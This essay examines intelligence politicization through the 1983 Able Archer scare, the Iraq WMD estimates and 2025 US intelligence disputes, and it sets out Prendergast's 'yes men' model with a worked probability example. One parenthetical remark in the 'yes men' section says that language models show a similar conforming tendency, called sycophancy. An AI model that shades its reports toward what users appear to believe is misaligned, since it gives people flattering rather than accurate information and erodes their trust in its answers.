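NATO held this exercise every year, and Soviet intelligence routinely followed it. The 1983 version had some new features. Headquarters used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Its messages also moved forces, on paper, from normal readiness through several stages of alert, while earlier exercises had kept them at general alert throughout. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) add in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* that the wider series had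 included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe.

The Soviet military reacted more strongly than in other years, flying more than 36 intelligence missions. From 4 to 10 November it suspended all other flights by the air forces concerned, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some units went on 30-minute readiness around the clock, with targets assigned. On 8 or 9 November, the KGB told its stations in Western Europe to report on a heightened alert at American bases and to check for signs of an impending nuclear attack.

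Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level in response. If US forces had raised it, Soviet observers would have had real military preparations to report. The board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Moscow might fear an attack. Perroots worried about the episode for years, and a letter he wrote before retiring in 1989 prompted the board's review.

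### How frightened were Soviet leaders?

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found the depth of their concern hard to gauge. Its best argument is that Soviet officials warned of an American attack in secret as well as in public, which makes the warnings harder to dismiss as propaganda. The Soviets also took burdensome precautions, such as shortening the launch times of missile submarines and, in 1984, no longer lending army trucks for the harvest. Jones and colleagues go further and write that the board's review shows the war scare was real.

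The answer depends on what "war scare" means. Soviet leaders could have feared that the United States was gaining the ability to win a nuclear war without believing that it was about to attack. Andropov seems to have drawn this distinction in July 1981, soon after his speech to the KGB, when he told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were getting ready for war but were "not willing to start" one.

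*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a 1995 study, based on those interviews, which found that American analysts had understated Moscow's fear of a first strike. Miles draws on what appears to be the same collection of interviews. In it, General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on nuclear doctrine, remembers great tension in 1983 but says that nobody thought an attack was imminent.

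Miles argues that the Politburo's behaviour doesn't fit a nuclear crisis. It held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the Politburo had never discussed the exercise. Andropov, the Soviet leader since November 1982, was seriously ill and might have discussed it privately, but his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits.

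The Soviet Union's allies were also calm. Before the exercise, the East German military reported that the nuclear scenario was for training and did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. East Germany's spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, reported no sign of preparations for war. This is good evidence that a competent intelligence service could recognise an exercise, but weaker evidence of what Moscow believed, since people there may have read the same facts differently.

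Soviet officers who later denied any panic had reputations to protect. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev said in 1991 that Gordievsky had invented his stories to improve his standing in the West and that nobody had considered war imminent. But the board reports that Akhromeyev was quoted in 1984 as saying war was "imminent". Because the source of that quotation is secret, the quotation can't prove he was lying, but it makes his denial less convincing.

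Much depends on Gordievsky's testimony, which has a different weakness. No copy of the telegram he remembered from 8 or 9 November has turned up in the archives. Miles notes that KGB officers in Washington do not remember it, but this hardly counts against Gordievsky, since the board describes the telegram as a message to stations in Western Europe. The board gives the same uncertain date as Gordievsky, which suggests that it relied on his account and so can't fully corroborate it. Gordievsky later told the writer Ben Macintyre that the exercise was a sign of growing paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

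People who cite Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian whose 1997 study brought the scare wider attention, are often less cautious than he was. According to Miles, Fischer noted that no document supported Gordievsky's specific claims about the exercise, and he later argued that American analysts had underestimated Soviet fear but that the exercise had not come close to causing a war.

The air force alert is the hardest fact for sceptics to explain. Miles thinks it was partly a normal response to a large exercise and partly a reminder to Washington that the Soviet Union was ready. But the board found that the Soviets had ordered many of the measures to be carried out secretly, so those measures could not have been meant as a reminder. Miles has a better argument about timing. He writes that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons, when a real attack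 under its cover would have been most likely. The board found that the flight ban lasted until the 10th and that the alert was over by the 11th. If the board is right, at least part of the alert continued into the most dangerous phase.

On balance, the evidence suggests that Moscow had a real and lasting fear of American superiority, and that some commanders were nervous in November 1983. It does not support the claim that Soviet leaders nearly launched a nuclear war because of RYAN.

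### The American estimate and the records that remain closed

American analysts were too sure that Moscow did not fear a strike. In May 1984 the intelligence agencies wrote in a national estimate that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. They attributed Soviet statements to the contrary to propaganda. The board complained that the agencies had explained away inconvenient facts and written confidently about the intentions of leaders they knew little about.

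The Soviet "War Scare", a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, recommended that analysts set out each plausible explanation, how probable it was, and what could happen if they wrongly rejected it. Propaganda might well have been the likeliest explanation in 1984. But if the fear was real and Washington ignored it, the next American exercise could start a war, while taking mere propaganda seriously would do much less harm. President Reagan got a different account in June 1984, when the CIA's director sent him a memo listing the Soviet preparations. Reagan called them "really scary".

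The KGB's archives have never been generally open to researchers, so Miles had to rely heavily on East German and Czechoslovak files. The KGB archives should contain the November telegram, if it existed, and the reports that headquarters wrote for Andropov based on material from its stations. Those reports would show whether anyone warned him that much of the material came from newspapers, or that the officers collecting it didn't believe in the threat. The computer model's monthly results would show whether it was in use before 1984.

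The order for the air force alert would be more conclusive evidence. If the General Staff gave a possible attack under cover of Able Archer as its reason, Miles's explanation of the alert would be wrong. If the General Staff cited only the usual precautions for a NATO exercise, the board would lose its strongest evidence that Soviet commanders feared a strike that week.

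## Was the intelligence on Iraq's weapons bent by political pressure?

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, and investigators later found that the agencies had been wrong about all three. Official inquiries in both countries found no evidence that politicians had forced analysts to change their conclusions, but most of the inquiries that examined what leaders told the public were more critical. Researchers still disagree about whether the leaders' wishes influenced the analysts in less obvious ways.

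### What the agencies claimed

On 9 September 2002, when Congress was about to debate the use of force in Iraq, members of the Senate's intelligence committee asked for a national intelligence estimate. The agencies normally took months to write one, but they wrote this ninety-page estimate in about three weeks.

The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002), an intelligence summary that was later released, stated that Iraq had biological weapons, could make more in mobile factories, and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Most agencies also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb by the end of the decade. The agencies had "high confidence" in the chemical and biological judgments and "moderate confidence" in the nuclear one.

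President Bush later appointed a commission, led by the former Democratic senator Charles Robb and the Republican judge Laurence Silberman, to explain what had gone wrong. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of 2005 compares the estimate with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had probably got rid of its biological agents by 1992. Saddam Hussein hoped to make chemical weapons again once UN sanctions ended, but the Survey Group found no credible sign that he had started. The agencies had been right about little except Iraq's missiles, whose range exceeded the UN limit.

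The public version of the intelligence was more confident than the classified one. The classified summary begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), published a few days later, omits "We judge that" from its opening. In the classified text, the agencies also admitted that they had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile before they estimated its size. The public paper gives the estimate without the admission. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks these omissions line by line.

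The WMD Commission blames muddle for the loss of phrases such as "we assess" from the public paper on Iraq's weapons. The White House had asked for that paper in May 2002, before anyone had requested a classified estimate. Officials worked on the two papers separately, and the phrases were lost when they tried to make them match. The historian Prados takes a darker view of the order of events in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*. The dates do show that the White House wanted a public paper months before it had a full assessment to base it on.

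### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim about mobile factories came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who was seeking asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him from early 2000 but would not let the Americans do so, saying he refused to speak to them and knew no English. American military intelligence had circulated almost 100 of his reports by September 2001. Its officers never tried to check whether he was reliable, because they saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought analysts would decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible.

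There were warning signs about Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of what he said but considered some of his behaviour typical of a fabricator. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that his trailers were supposed to take. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put it up temporarily to deceive the satellites.

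The agencies left these doubts out of the estimate. They attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources, but three of the four had supplied only one report each. Military intelligence had declared one of these three a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to recall his report, so analysts started using it again in July. The estimate's drafters also described Curveball as "credible". They apparently meant that the equipment he described would work, but most readers would have thought he was reliable.

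More serious doubts arose that autumn, when a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be making things up. At a meeting in December, the division's staff argued that nobody should rely on him, but a biological weapons analyst defended him. The aide who had called the meeting deferred to her and wrote a summary that played down the doubts. The commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder when people put it in writing and as it moved up the agency. In one email, the officer who most distrusted him wrote that he had been "embellishing, a bit".

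The division chief said he had warned both the CIA's director, George Tenet, and Tenet's deputy about Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the UN on 5 February 2003. Both men denied it. Powell had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from his speech, but he still described an eyewitness to an accident that had killed twelve technicians in 1998. The eyewitness was Curveball, and travel records later showed that he had been outside Iraq at the time. The CIA withdrew his reporting in May 2004, and in 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had lied.

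Political pressure explains little of the Curveball case. Curveball started talking while Bill Clinton was president, and German and American officers made most of the mistakes without encouragement from the White House.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium. The CIA thought they were rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were more likely the bodies of small artillery rockets.

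The Energy Department had the better evidence about what the tubes were for. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy in its 81-millimetre rockets, and those rockets had exactly the same dimensions as the new tubes. As centrifuge rotors, the tubes would have been so inefficient that Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 centrifuges or more, and no country building a bomb in secret had ever run that many.

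The CIA drew support from the army's experts on conventional weapons, who considered the tubes a poor choice for rockets. But the army's two main analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, which the Energy Department had published in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that the Iraqis had copied. The agency turned him down, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. When the Iraqis said the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story.

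The estimate included the dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote a long one, accepting the Energy Department's view of the tubes and finding no compelling case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association, Carl Ford, who ran the bureau, also raised the possibility that Iraq had not restarted the programme with senior officials before the war.

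The usual phrase "most agencies" obscured differences in the agencies' expertise and reasoning. Each agency's opinion counted equally, so those that specialised in intercepts and maps had as much say about centrifuges as the Energy Department. The agencies in the majority also disagreed about their reasons. The CIA said that without the tubes it would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The Energy Department dismissed the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other evidence, which the commission considered very thin.

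The public heard even less of the dissent. On 8 September 2002, Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes, although the Energy Department had been arguing the opposite for more than a year. The CIA's public paper mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but its readers could not tell that these included the government's own centrifuge experts.

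### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of yellowcake, a refined uranium ore. The estimate mentioned the deal on page 24, said its status was unknown, and left it out of the key judgments. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the reports of Iraqi uranium-buying in Africa "highly dubious", but that opinion appeared sixty pages later, in an annex about aluminium tubes.

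On 9 October an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of documents about the supposed sale. State Department analysts soon warned that they might be forgeries. For months CIA analysts neither examined the documents nor mentioned the warning when officials asked about the deal. One letter gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday. UN nuclear inspectors recognized the forgery as soon as they received copies.

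Tenet had the uranium claim taken out of a speech Bush gave in October. It returned in the State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, when Bush said that the British government "has learned" that Saddam had recently sought uranium from Africa. By citing Britain, Bush avoided vouching for the American evidence, and by saying "learned", he presented a foreign service's report as an established fact. The CIA reviewed the speech, and nobody there asked for the line to be removed.

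The British have never withdrawn the claim. They said it came from other intelligence, about an Iraqi official's visit to Niger in 1999, and a British inquiry under Lord Butler called it "well-founded" in 2004. But the Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. It found a record of Iraqi diplomats in Nairobi turning down a businessman who offered them uranium.

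### Weapons ready in 45 minutes

In late August 2002 MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, received a report that Iraqi forces could have chemical and biological munitions ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes. An established source had passed on the claim from someone else. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's intelligence assessments, included the claim in a classified paper on 9 September. The committee's analysts assumed it referred to battlefield munitions, such as shells that soldiers would move from a nearby store to their guns.

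The government published a dossier on 24 September that left this assumption out. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that Iraq's military planning allowed for some weapons of mass destruction to be ready within 45 minutes of an order. That day London's *Evening Standard* ran the headline "45 minutes from attack", and the *Sun* said British troops in Cyprus were at risk. Blair told Parliament in 2004 that when it voted for war he had not known that the claim applied only to battlefield weapons.

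There is some evidence of political involvement in the wording. One draft said that Iraq "may" be able to deploy the weapons in 45 minutes. Blair's communications director, Alastair Campbell, pointed out that this was weaker than the summary, and the committee's chairman, John Scarlett, strengthened it. Scarlett later said that he had only brought the sentence into line with the original intelligence. Campbell's request was reasonable if the original report was sound, but weakening the summary would have fixed the inconsistency just as easily.

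Brian Jones, who led the chemical and biological weapons experts on the defence ministry's intelligence staff, complained in writing that parts of the dossier were too strong. His superiors overruled him partly because of a new MI6 report that he and his staff were not allowed to read. MI6 withdrew that report in July 2003.

### The Pentagon's own briefing on al-Qaida

Some officials didn't rely on the agencies' judgments at all. Two Pentagon offices under Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, compiled their own intelligence on Iraq, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* (2008).

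Feith's staff re-examined raw intelligence reports for links between Iraq and al-Qaida. In September 2002 they briefed Rice's deputy and the vice president's chief of staff, and listed an alleged meeting in Prague between one of the 11 September hijackers and an Iraqi intelligence officer as a "known" contact. The CIA doubted that the meeting had taken place. Feith's staff had given Tenet the briefing a month earlier, but for the White House they added a slide criticising how the agencies assessed such reports. The agencies therefore had no chance to answer the criticism in front of the people who heard it.

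The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that what Feith's staff had done was inappropriate but not illegal. Feith maintains that they were criticising intelligence, as officials should, and not producing it. He has a point, since policymakers who never question analysts will miss many mistakes. But his staff had replaced an assessment with a selection of reports and shown it to senior officials without the analysts' objections.

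### What the inquiries could and could not find

People often quote the official inquiries as if they had all answered the same question. The table shows how different their tasks were.

| Inquiry | Subject | Main evidence | Pressure on analysts | Public claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, 2004 | How US agencies collected and assessed intelligence | Agency documents, interviews | No evidence of attempts to coerce or influence them | Postponed |
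| Butler, 2004 | British intelligence on weapons and its use | Classified assessments, source reports, private testimony | No deliberate distortion, but assessors were under strain | Dossier implied firmer evidence than existed |
| WMD Commission, 2005 | Why US agencies were wrong | Agency documents, hundreds of unsworn interviews | No judgment changed under pressure | Outside its remit |
| Senate committee, 2008 | Officials' statements and the Pentagon policy office | Speeches compared with the intelligence of the time | Not its subject | Weapons claims mostly supported, claims of an al-Qaida partnership not |
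| Chilcot, 2016 | British policy on Iraq, 2001–2009 | Government papers, more than 150 witnesses | No evidence that Blair's office improperly influenced the dossier | Threat presented with unjustified certainty |

Two of the five inquiries did not examine whether officials misused intelligence in their public statements, so they could not clear anyone of doing so. The WMD Commission explains in an endnote that the president had not authorised it to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received. In 2004 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained in a statement attached to the committee's report that it had put off the "central issue" to a second phase. The website for Feith's memoir, War and Decision, cites both inquiries in defence of policy officials. They support him on pressure, but they have little bearing on what officials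 told the public.

The second phase took another four years, and the committee approved it by ten votes to five, with most Republicans opposed. Rockefeller (2008), in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, told the Senate that this phase compared officials' statements with the intelligence they had at the time. Most of what officials said about chemical and biological weapons matched the agencies' wrong judgments, but on nuclear weapons they left out the agencies' disagreements. The committee found no support for the suggestion that Iraq and al-Qaida were partners, and it found that intelligence contradicted Bush's claim that Saddam was prepared to arm terrorists against the United States. In the October estimate, the agencies had written that Iraq seemed "for now" to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on America.

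So officials did misuse some of the intelligence. They exaggerated most about al-Qaida, where the analysts had given them the least help.

### Why analysts might deny pressure and still feel it

The commission asked the analysts whether political pressure had changed their judgments, and all of them said no. Their answers deserve some weight because some of the witnesses had reason to complain. A former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, the main dissenter on the nuclear question, said that policymakers had "never once" pressed for the right answer. Slate's *The Big Idea* isn't quite fair when it accuses the commission of counting only explicit demands as politicization, because the commission also looked for analysts who had slanted their work to please officials without being told to.

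The commission relied heavily on analysts' own accounts, which could only reveal influence they had noticed. Its own evidence suggests that officials' wishes mattered even where nobody reported pressure. The Energy Department analyst who helped negotiate the estimate denied any pressure, direct or indirect, but added that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". A former senior intelligence officer said that the department's position "made sense politically but not substantively". The department's officials could see, without being threatened, that dissenting on both the tubes and reconstitution would cause more trouble than dissenting on the tubes alone.

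The commission also quotes the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, who coordinated the agencies' work on the region. He described a "zeitgeist" in which war seemed inevitable, but said it had not dictated the conclusions and he couldn't see how analysts could have reached different ones. Pillar held that post from 2000 to 2005. In his 2010 chapter, he wrote that awareness of what policymakers wanted was "almost certainly" one reason the agencies did not look harder at innocent explanations for Saddam's behaviour. He may have changed his mind after leaving government, but both statements can be true. The analysts may have drawn the obvious conclusion from the evidence they had, while their sense of what leaders wanted affected how hard they looked for other explanations.

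Other evidence of a bad climate is weaker than it looks. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) considers it most damning that the CIA removed two analysts who had questioned Curveball. In fact, only one had questioned him; the other wanted to reassess Iraq's chemical weapons. Both spoke up in late 2003, after the invasion, so their treatment can't have influenced the estimate. It does suggest that the CIA's weapons centre punished people who admitted mistakes, but the centre was apparently no worse than the rest of the agency. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of its analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytical branch.

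### Honest mistake or hardened judgment?

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in a 2006 article about the inquiries, argued that politicization was not the main cause of the failure. He thought the analysts had plausibly inferred that Iraq still had weapons programmes. Saddam had used chemical weapons and had hidden much of his nuclear programme before 1991. He had then put up with years of sanctions that he could have ended by cooperating with inspectors, which made little sense if he had nothing to hide. Jervis thought the analysts had done poor work, but that better work would only have made them less certain, and would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

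He also pointed out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, such as France and Germany, believed Iraq had some of these weapons. Their governments had no reason to want that conclusion. This is good evidence that the belief could arise without political pressure, but the services' judgments were not independent, since several of them were reading Curveball's reports. Some services were also more careful. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, for example, noted that it had no definitive intelligence linking the aluminium tubes to a nuclear programme.

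Jervis's best argument is that officials pressed the CIA harder about links between Iraq and al-Qaida than about weapons, and its analysts still refused to describe an alliance. If pressure did not work there, it probably does not explain the weapons judgments. Pillar replies that the fight over al-Qaida left analysts less willing to have another. The weapons claims were also easier to leave unchallenged because almost everyone already believed them. On his account, pressure is most effective when it pushes people toward conclusions they already favor.

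Rovner tests his theory about leaders who need to sell a policy by examining the American and British governments, which were both trying to persuade a doubtful public. He finds that the theory explains politicization better than the agencies' habits or the personalities involved. It predicts that estimates will become more certain as the campaign to sell the policy intensifies, even if the evidence does not improve.

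The record of the estimates partly supports each side. In December 2000, in their last full assessment before the 2002 estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to restart its nuclear programme. They also could not confirm that it had made biological agents. By the summer of 2001, the CIA already favoured the view that the tubes were for centrifuges. In October 2001, its weapons centre concluded from Curveball's reports that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. The tubes and almost all of Curveball's reports arrived before the 11 September attacks and well before the public campaign for war, which fits Jervis's account.

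The changes in 2002 are harder for him to explain. That spring the CIA received the foreign service's warning about Curveball, and military intelligence disowned one of the sources who had seemed to confirm his story. The case for mobile laboratories was therefore weaker in September than in January. Yet Tenet told senators in September that "we know" Iraq had developed them, and in October the agencies declared high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Rovner's theory predicts this combination of rising confidence and weakening evidence.

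The estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile also rose that year, from 10–100 tonnes to 100–500 tonnes. Analysts based the change mainly on satellite photographs of suspicious activity. They hadn't realised that the satellites were photographing these sites more often, so some of the activity that seemed new may have been going on earlier without being photographed. This was an ordinary technical mistake, though leaders' interest in Iraq may have been one reason for taking more photographs.

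Jervis seems right about why analysts believed Iraq had weapons. Pillar and Rovner probably explain part of why they sounded so sure, and Jervis himself allowed that the political atmosphere may have added to their confidence. It is hard to say how large that part was, because analysts had other reasons to assume the worst. They had badly underestimated Iraq before 1991, and the attacks of 11 September had shown what could happen if they missed a threat. By the autumn of 2002 many of them also expected a war, and soldiers could have gone into battle without protective suits if analysts had wrongly ruled out nerve gas.

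## Why do subordinates tell leaders what they want to hear?

Leaders can ignore an intelligence assessment they dislike. No law requires a president to read one, and most leaders have advisers they would rather listen to. Pressing an agency to change its conclusion takes effort and may cause a scandal, so it is odd that leaders ever do it. Rovner attributes it to their need for public support. In the economist Canice Prendergast's theory, a subordinate may bend his report even if nobody presses him.

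### A leader with a policy to sell

Rovner argues that leaders press for a particular answer only when they have publicly committed to a policy and face a "critical constituency". The public commitment means that backing down would make them look weak. He uses "critical constituency" for any domestic group that can wreck the policy or end the leader's career, such as the voters, the legislature, the leader's own party or a single-issue lobby.

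An endorsement from the intelligence agencies helps a leader because his critics cannot check it and the agencies have a reputation for staying out of politics. It also lets him hint that he knows more than he can reveal. But caveats weaken the endorsement, and any sign that the agencies disagree with him gives his opponents something to quote, so he has reason to want both removed.

Rovner expects leaders to pressure intelligence agencies after they have committed to a policy and met opposition, but not when the issue is obscure or the policy is popular, because dissent then does them little political harm. He also expects more open pressure when the political danger is greater, since hints take time to work. Cases in which leaders bent assessments on policies that nobody opposed would be evidence against his theory.

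President Johnson's treatment of the CIA fits these predictions. In 1964 the agency's Office of National Estimates challenged the domino theory, the idea that if South Vietnam fell to communism its neighbours would follow. This undercut a main argument for American involvement, yet the White House ignored the office's estimates and did not ask for changes. Johnson had avoided a firm commitment, and a Gallup poll early that year found that only 37% of Americans were paying more than fleeting attention to Vietnam. By 1967 he had committed himself to a war of attrition and faced an antiwar movement and a restless Congress. That year his officials pressed the CIA to accept the military's count of enemy troops.

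Another possible explanation is that pressure may work better on people who are close to the president. John McCone, the CIA director in 1964, had a cold relationship with Johnson, while Richard Helms, who was director by 1967, had a regular seat at high-level policy discussions. Rovner admits that this explanation fits the outcome in Vietnam, but it does not fit what happened under President Nixon. Nixon distrusted the CIA and disliked Helms, so by this reasoning he should have ignored the agency. Instead, his administration pressed in 1969 for a more alarming estimate of a Soviet missile, the SS-9.

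President Ford's change of policy is also good evidence. In his first year he favoured détente, a relaxation of tension with Moscow, and resisted proposals to let outside hardliners challenge the agencies' view of Soviet forces. In early 1976, under attack from the right of his party, he publicly abandoned détente. That May he authorised such a group, known as Team B.

Rovner found politicization in five of the six cases he used to test his theory. The 1964 estimates are the only case in which a leader left the analysts alone, so he has little evidence for his predictions about when leaders will not apply pressure. He also limits the theory to democracies, so it does not cover Golikov, who told Stalin to disregard the warnings of a German attack even though Stalin had no voters to persuade.

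### A subordinate judged by agreement

A superior wants his subordinates to work hard on a question, but he often has no way of learning the right answer, so he may have only his own opinion to judge their work by. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this gives subordinates a reason to conform to the superior's opinion. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the model in simple terms. The boss has a rough estimate of some number, and the employee can work to get a better one. The boss rewards the employee according to how close the two estimates are. If the employee can find out something about the boss's estimate, the employee benefits from shading his own towards it.

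A made-up example with only two possible answers shows how little it takes for subordinates to tell leaders what they want to hear. Suppose a neighbouring country is as likely to attack as not. An analyst who studies the evidence reaches the right answer 80% of the time. His superior has a separately formed hunch that is right 60% of the time. The superior will promote the analyst if the report agrees with the hunch.

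At first the analyst does not know what his superior thinks. His evidence, which has an 80% chance of being right, points to an attack. If it is right, there is a 60% chance that the superior also expects an attack. If it is wrong, there is a 40% chance that the superior has made the same mistake. The chance that they agree is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%, so the analyst does best to report honestly. An analyst who did no work and guessed would match his superior only half the time. Judging reports by whether they match the superior's view is crude, but here it rewards both effort and honesty.

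Then the superior makes a remark which suggests that he expects no attack. Suppose such remarks reflect his real opinion 75% of the time. The chance that he expects an attack but makes the remark anyway is 0.56 × 0.25, or 0.14, and the chance that he expects no attack and makes it is 0.44 × 0.75, or 0.33. The analyst can therefore put the chance that his superior expects no attack at 0.33 out of 0.47, or about 70%. He still puts the chance of an attack at about 77%, down from 80% because his superior's hunch is weak evidence too. If he wants the promotion, he should report that no attack is coming. Any remark that reflects the superior's opinion more than 56% of the time would have the same effect, because the analyst's own evidence predicts that opinion correctly only 56% of the time.

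Suppose the superior expects no attack. Because his hunches are right 60% of the time, he should put the chance of an attack at 40%. An honest report of an attack would have raised it to 73%. Instead he gets a report that agrees with him, and if he takes it as honest, he lowers the chance to 14%. But the analyst would have followed the superior's remark whatever the evidence showed, so the report contains no information about the neighbour and the chance should stay at 40%.

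The superior in this example never asked for flattery and punished nobody. Real organisations usually add other reasons to conform. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a preprint about information in organisations, points out that a subordinate who contradicts his boss may look incompetent and can expect a closer check of his reasoning. Pillar saw this at the CIA, where managers sent unwelcome drafts back more often. Rivalry can also make it worse. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, find that competition between employees can turn them into yes-men who stick too closely to preconceived ideas. (Language models can show a similar tendency, called sycophancy.)

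Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Their solution may be of limited use to an intelligence service, which rewards analysts with promotions and access to important people and can hardly write precise terms for either.

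*Why Yes Men* raises the more practical objection that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear, whereas a boss in Prendergast's model should hide his until the report is in. The post suggests that these bosses want their staff to agree with them in front of others because their own superiors would think less of a manager whose staff disagreed with him. Rovner's president is in much the same position, with Congress and the voters as his superiors.

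### Orders, questions and control of access

Leaders can pressure analysts openly or in ways few people would notice. Bollfrass, in *How does intelligence become politicized?*, describes a scale devised by the political scientist Glenn Hastedt. At the blunt end, officials coerce analysts into a conclusion or overrule them. At the subtle end, they change the assumptions behind an analysis, the rules for reaching a judgment or the institution where the analysts work. Events in the United States since January 2025 provide examples from both ends, although most people who have described them are critics of the Trump administration.

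Days after the inauguration, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces national estimates, whether Venezuela's government had directed the criminal gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, then on the White House's National Security Council staff, passed on the request. She writes that the question came from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, and closely matched the wording of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which the administration wanted to use to deport Venezuelans. Officials had a legitimate reason to ask whether the facts met the law's test, but the analysts could also tell from the question which answer would be useful.

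The council concluded in February that such coordination was unlikely. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, emails that later became public show that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence (DNI), then told the council's leaders to revise the assessment so that it could not be "used against the DNI or POTUS" (the president). The council finished a new version in early April, with softer language but the same judgment. The government released it in early May under the Freedom of Information Act, and within days Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy.

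Investigators rarely find a written request that states its political motive, as this one does. It shows that an official tried to politicize the assessment, though he mostly failed, because the main judgment survived. The reason for the dismissals is less certain. Curlee writes that Gabbard removed the chair because he held firm. But the chair had delivered the revised version about a month earlier, so its publication may have provoked her instead.

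The episode fits Rovner's theory fairly well. The administration had publicly tied the gang to the Venezuelan government and had to defend that claim in court. Judges could block the policy, so they meet Rovner's definition of a critical constituency, although they are not among the groups he lists.

Gabbard also moved the council, and the office that prepares the president's daily intelligence briefing, from CIA headquarters to her own. Just Security reports that a new group would review sensitive assessments before the other agencies formally discussed them. That group could soften drafts before other agencies had a formal text to dissent from. A director is entitled to reorganise her staff, and neither change proves that anyone altered a judgment.

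### Punishment

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the security clearances of 51 former officers who, in Curlee's words, "had spoken on Russian election interference". Gabbard announced 37 more revocations in August 2025. Former officers often need a clearance for their next job, so losing one can deprive them of their livelihood. The CIA also retracted 19 finished assessments on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said they had failed to meet standards of objectivity.

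The administration also removed the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In June 2025, after American forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the agency judged that the strikes had done less damage than the president claimed. Betts, in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, notes that the agency had called its assessment preliminary and given it "low confidence", and that the administration repudiated it after the press obtained it. Curlee writes that the director lost his job because of such assessments, in the period leading up to the later war with Iran. The order of events makes this plausible, but she cites no document that gives the reason.

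A dismissal also affects analysts who never received an order. In the example of the analyst and his superior, the analyst lost only a promotion by disagreeing in his report. If he could lose his job and his clearance, he would have a reason to conform even if he cared little about promotion. He also would not need to infer the president's opinion from a stray remark, because the president had announced it.

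Rovner expected leaders to hide direct pressure, because exposure would hurt them politically. Yet Gabbard's deputy chief of staff defended the council dismissals on social media. One likely reason is that many of Trump's supporters already saw the agencies as part of a hostile "deep state", and so saw the firings as reform. If a leader's supporters distrust the agencies, exposure hurts him much less than Rovner assumed, but the agencies' endorsement also helps him less.

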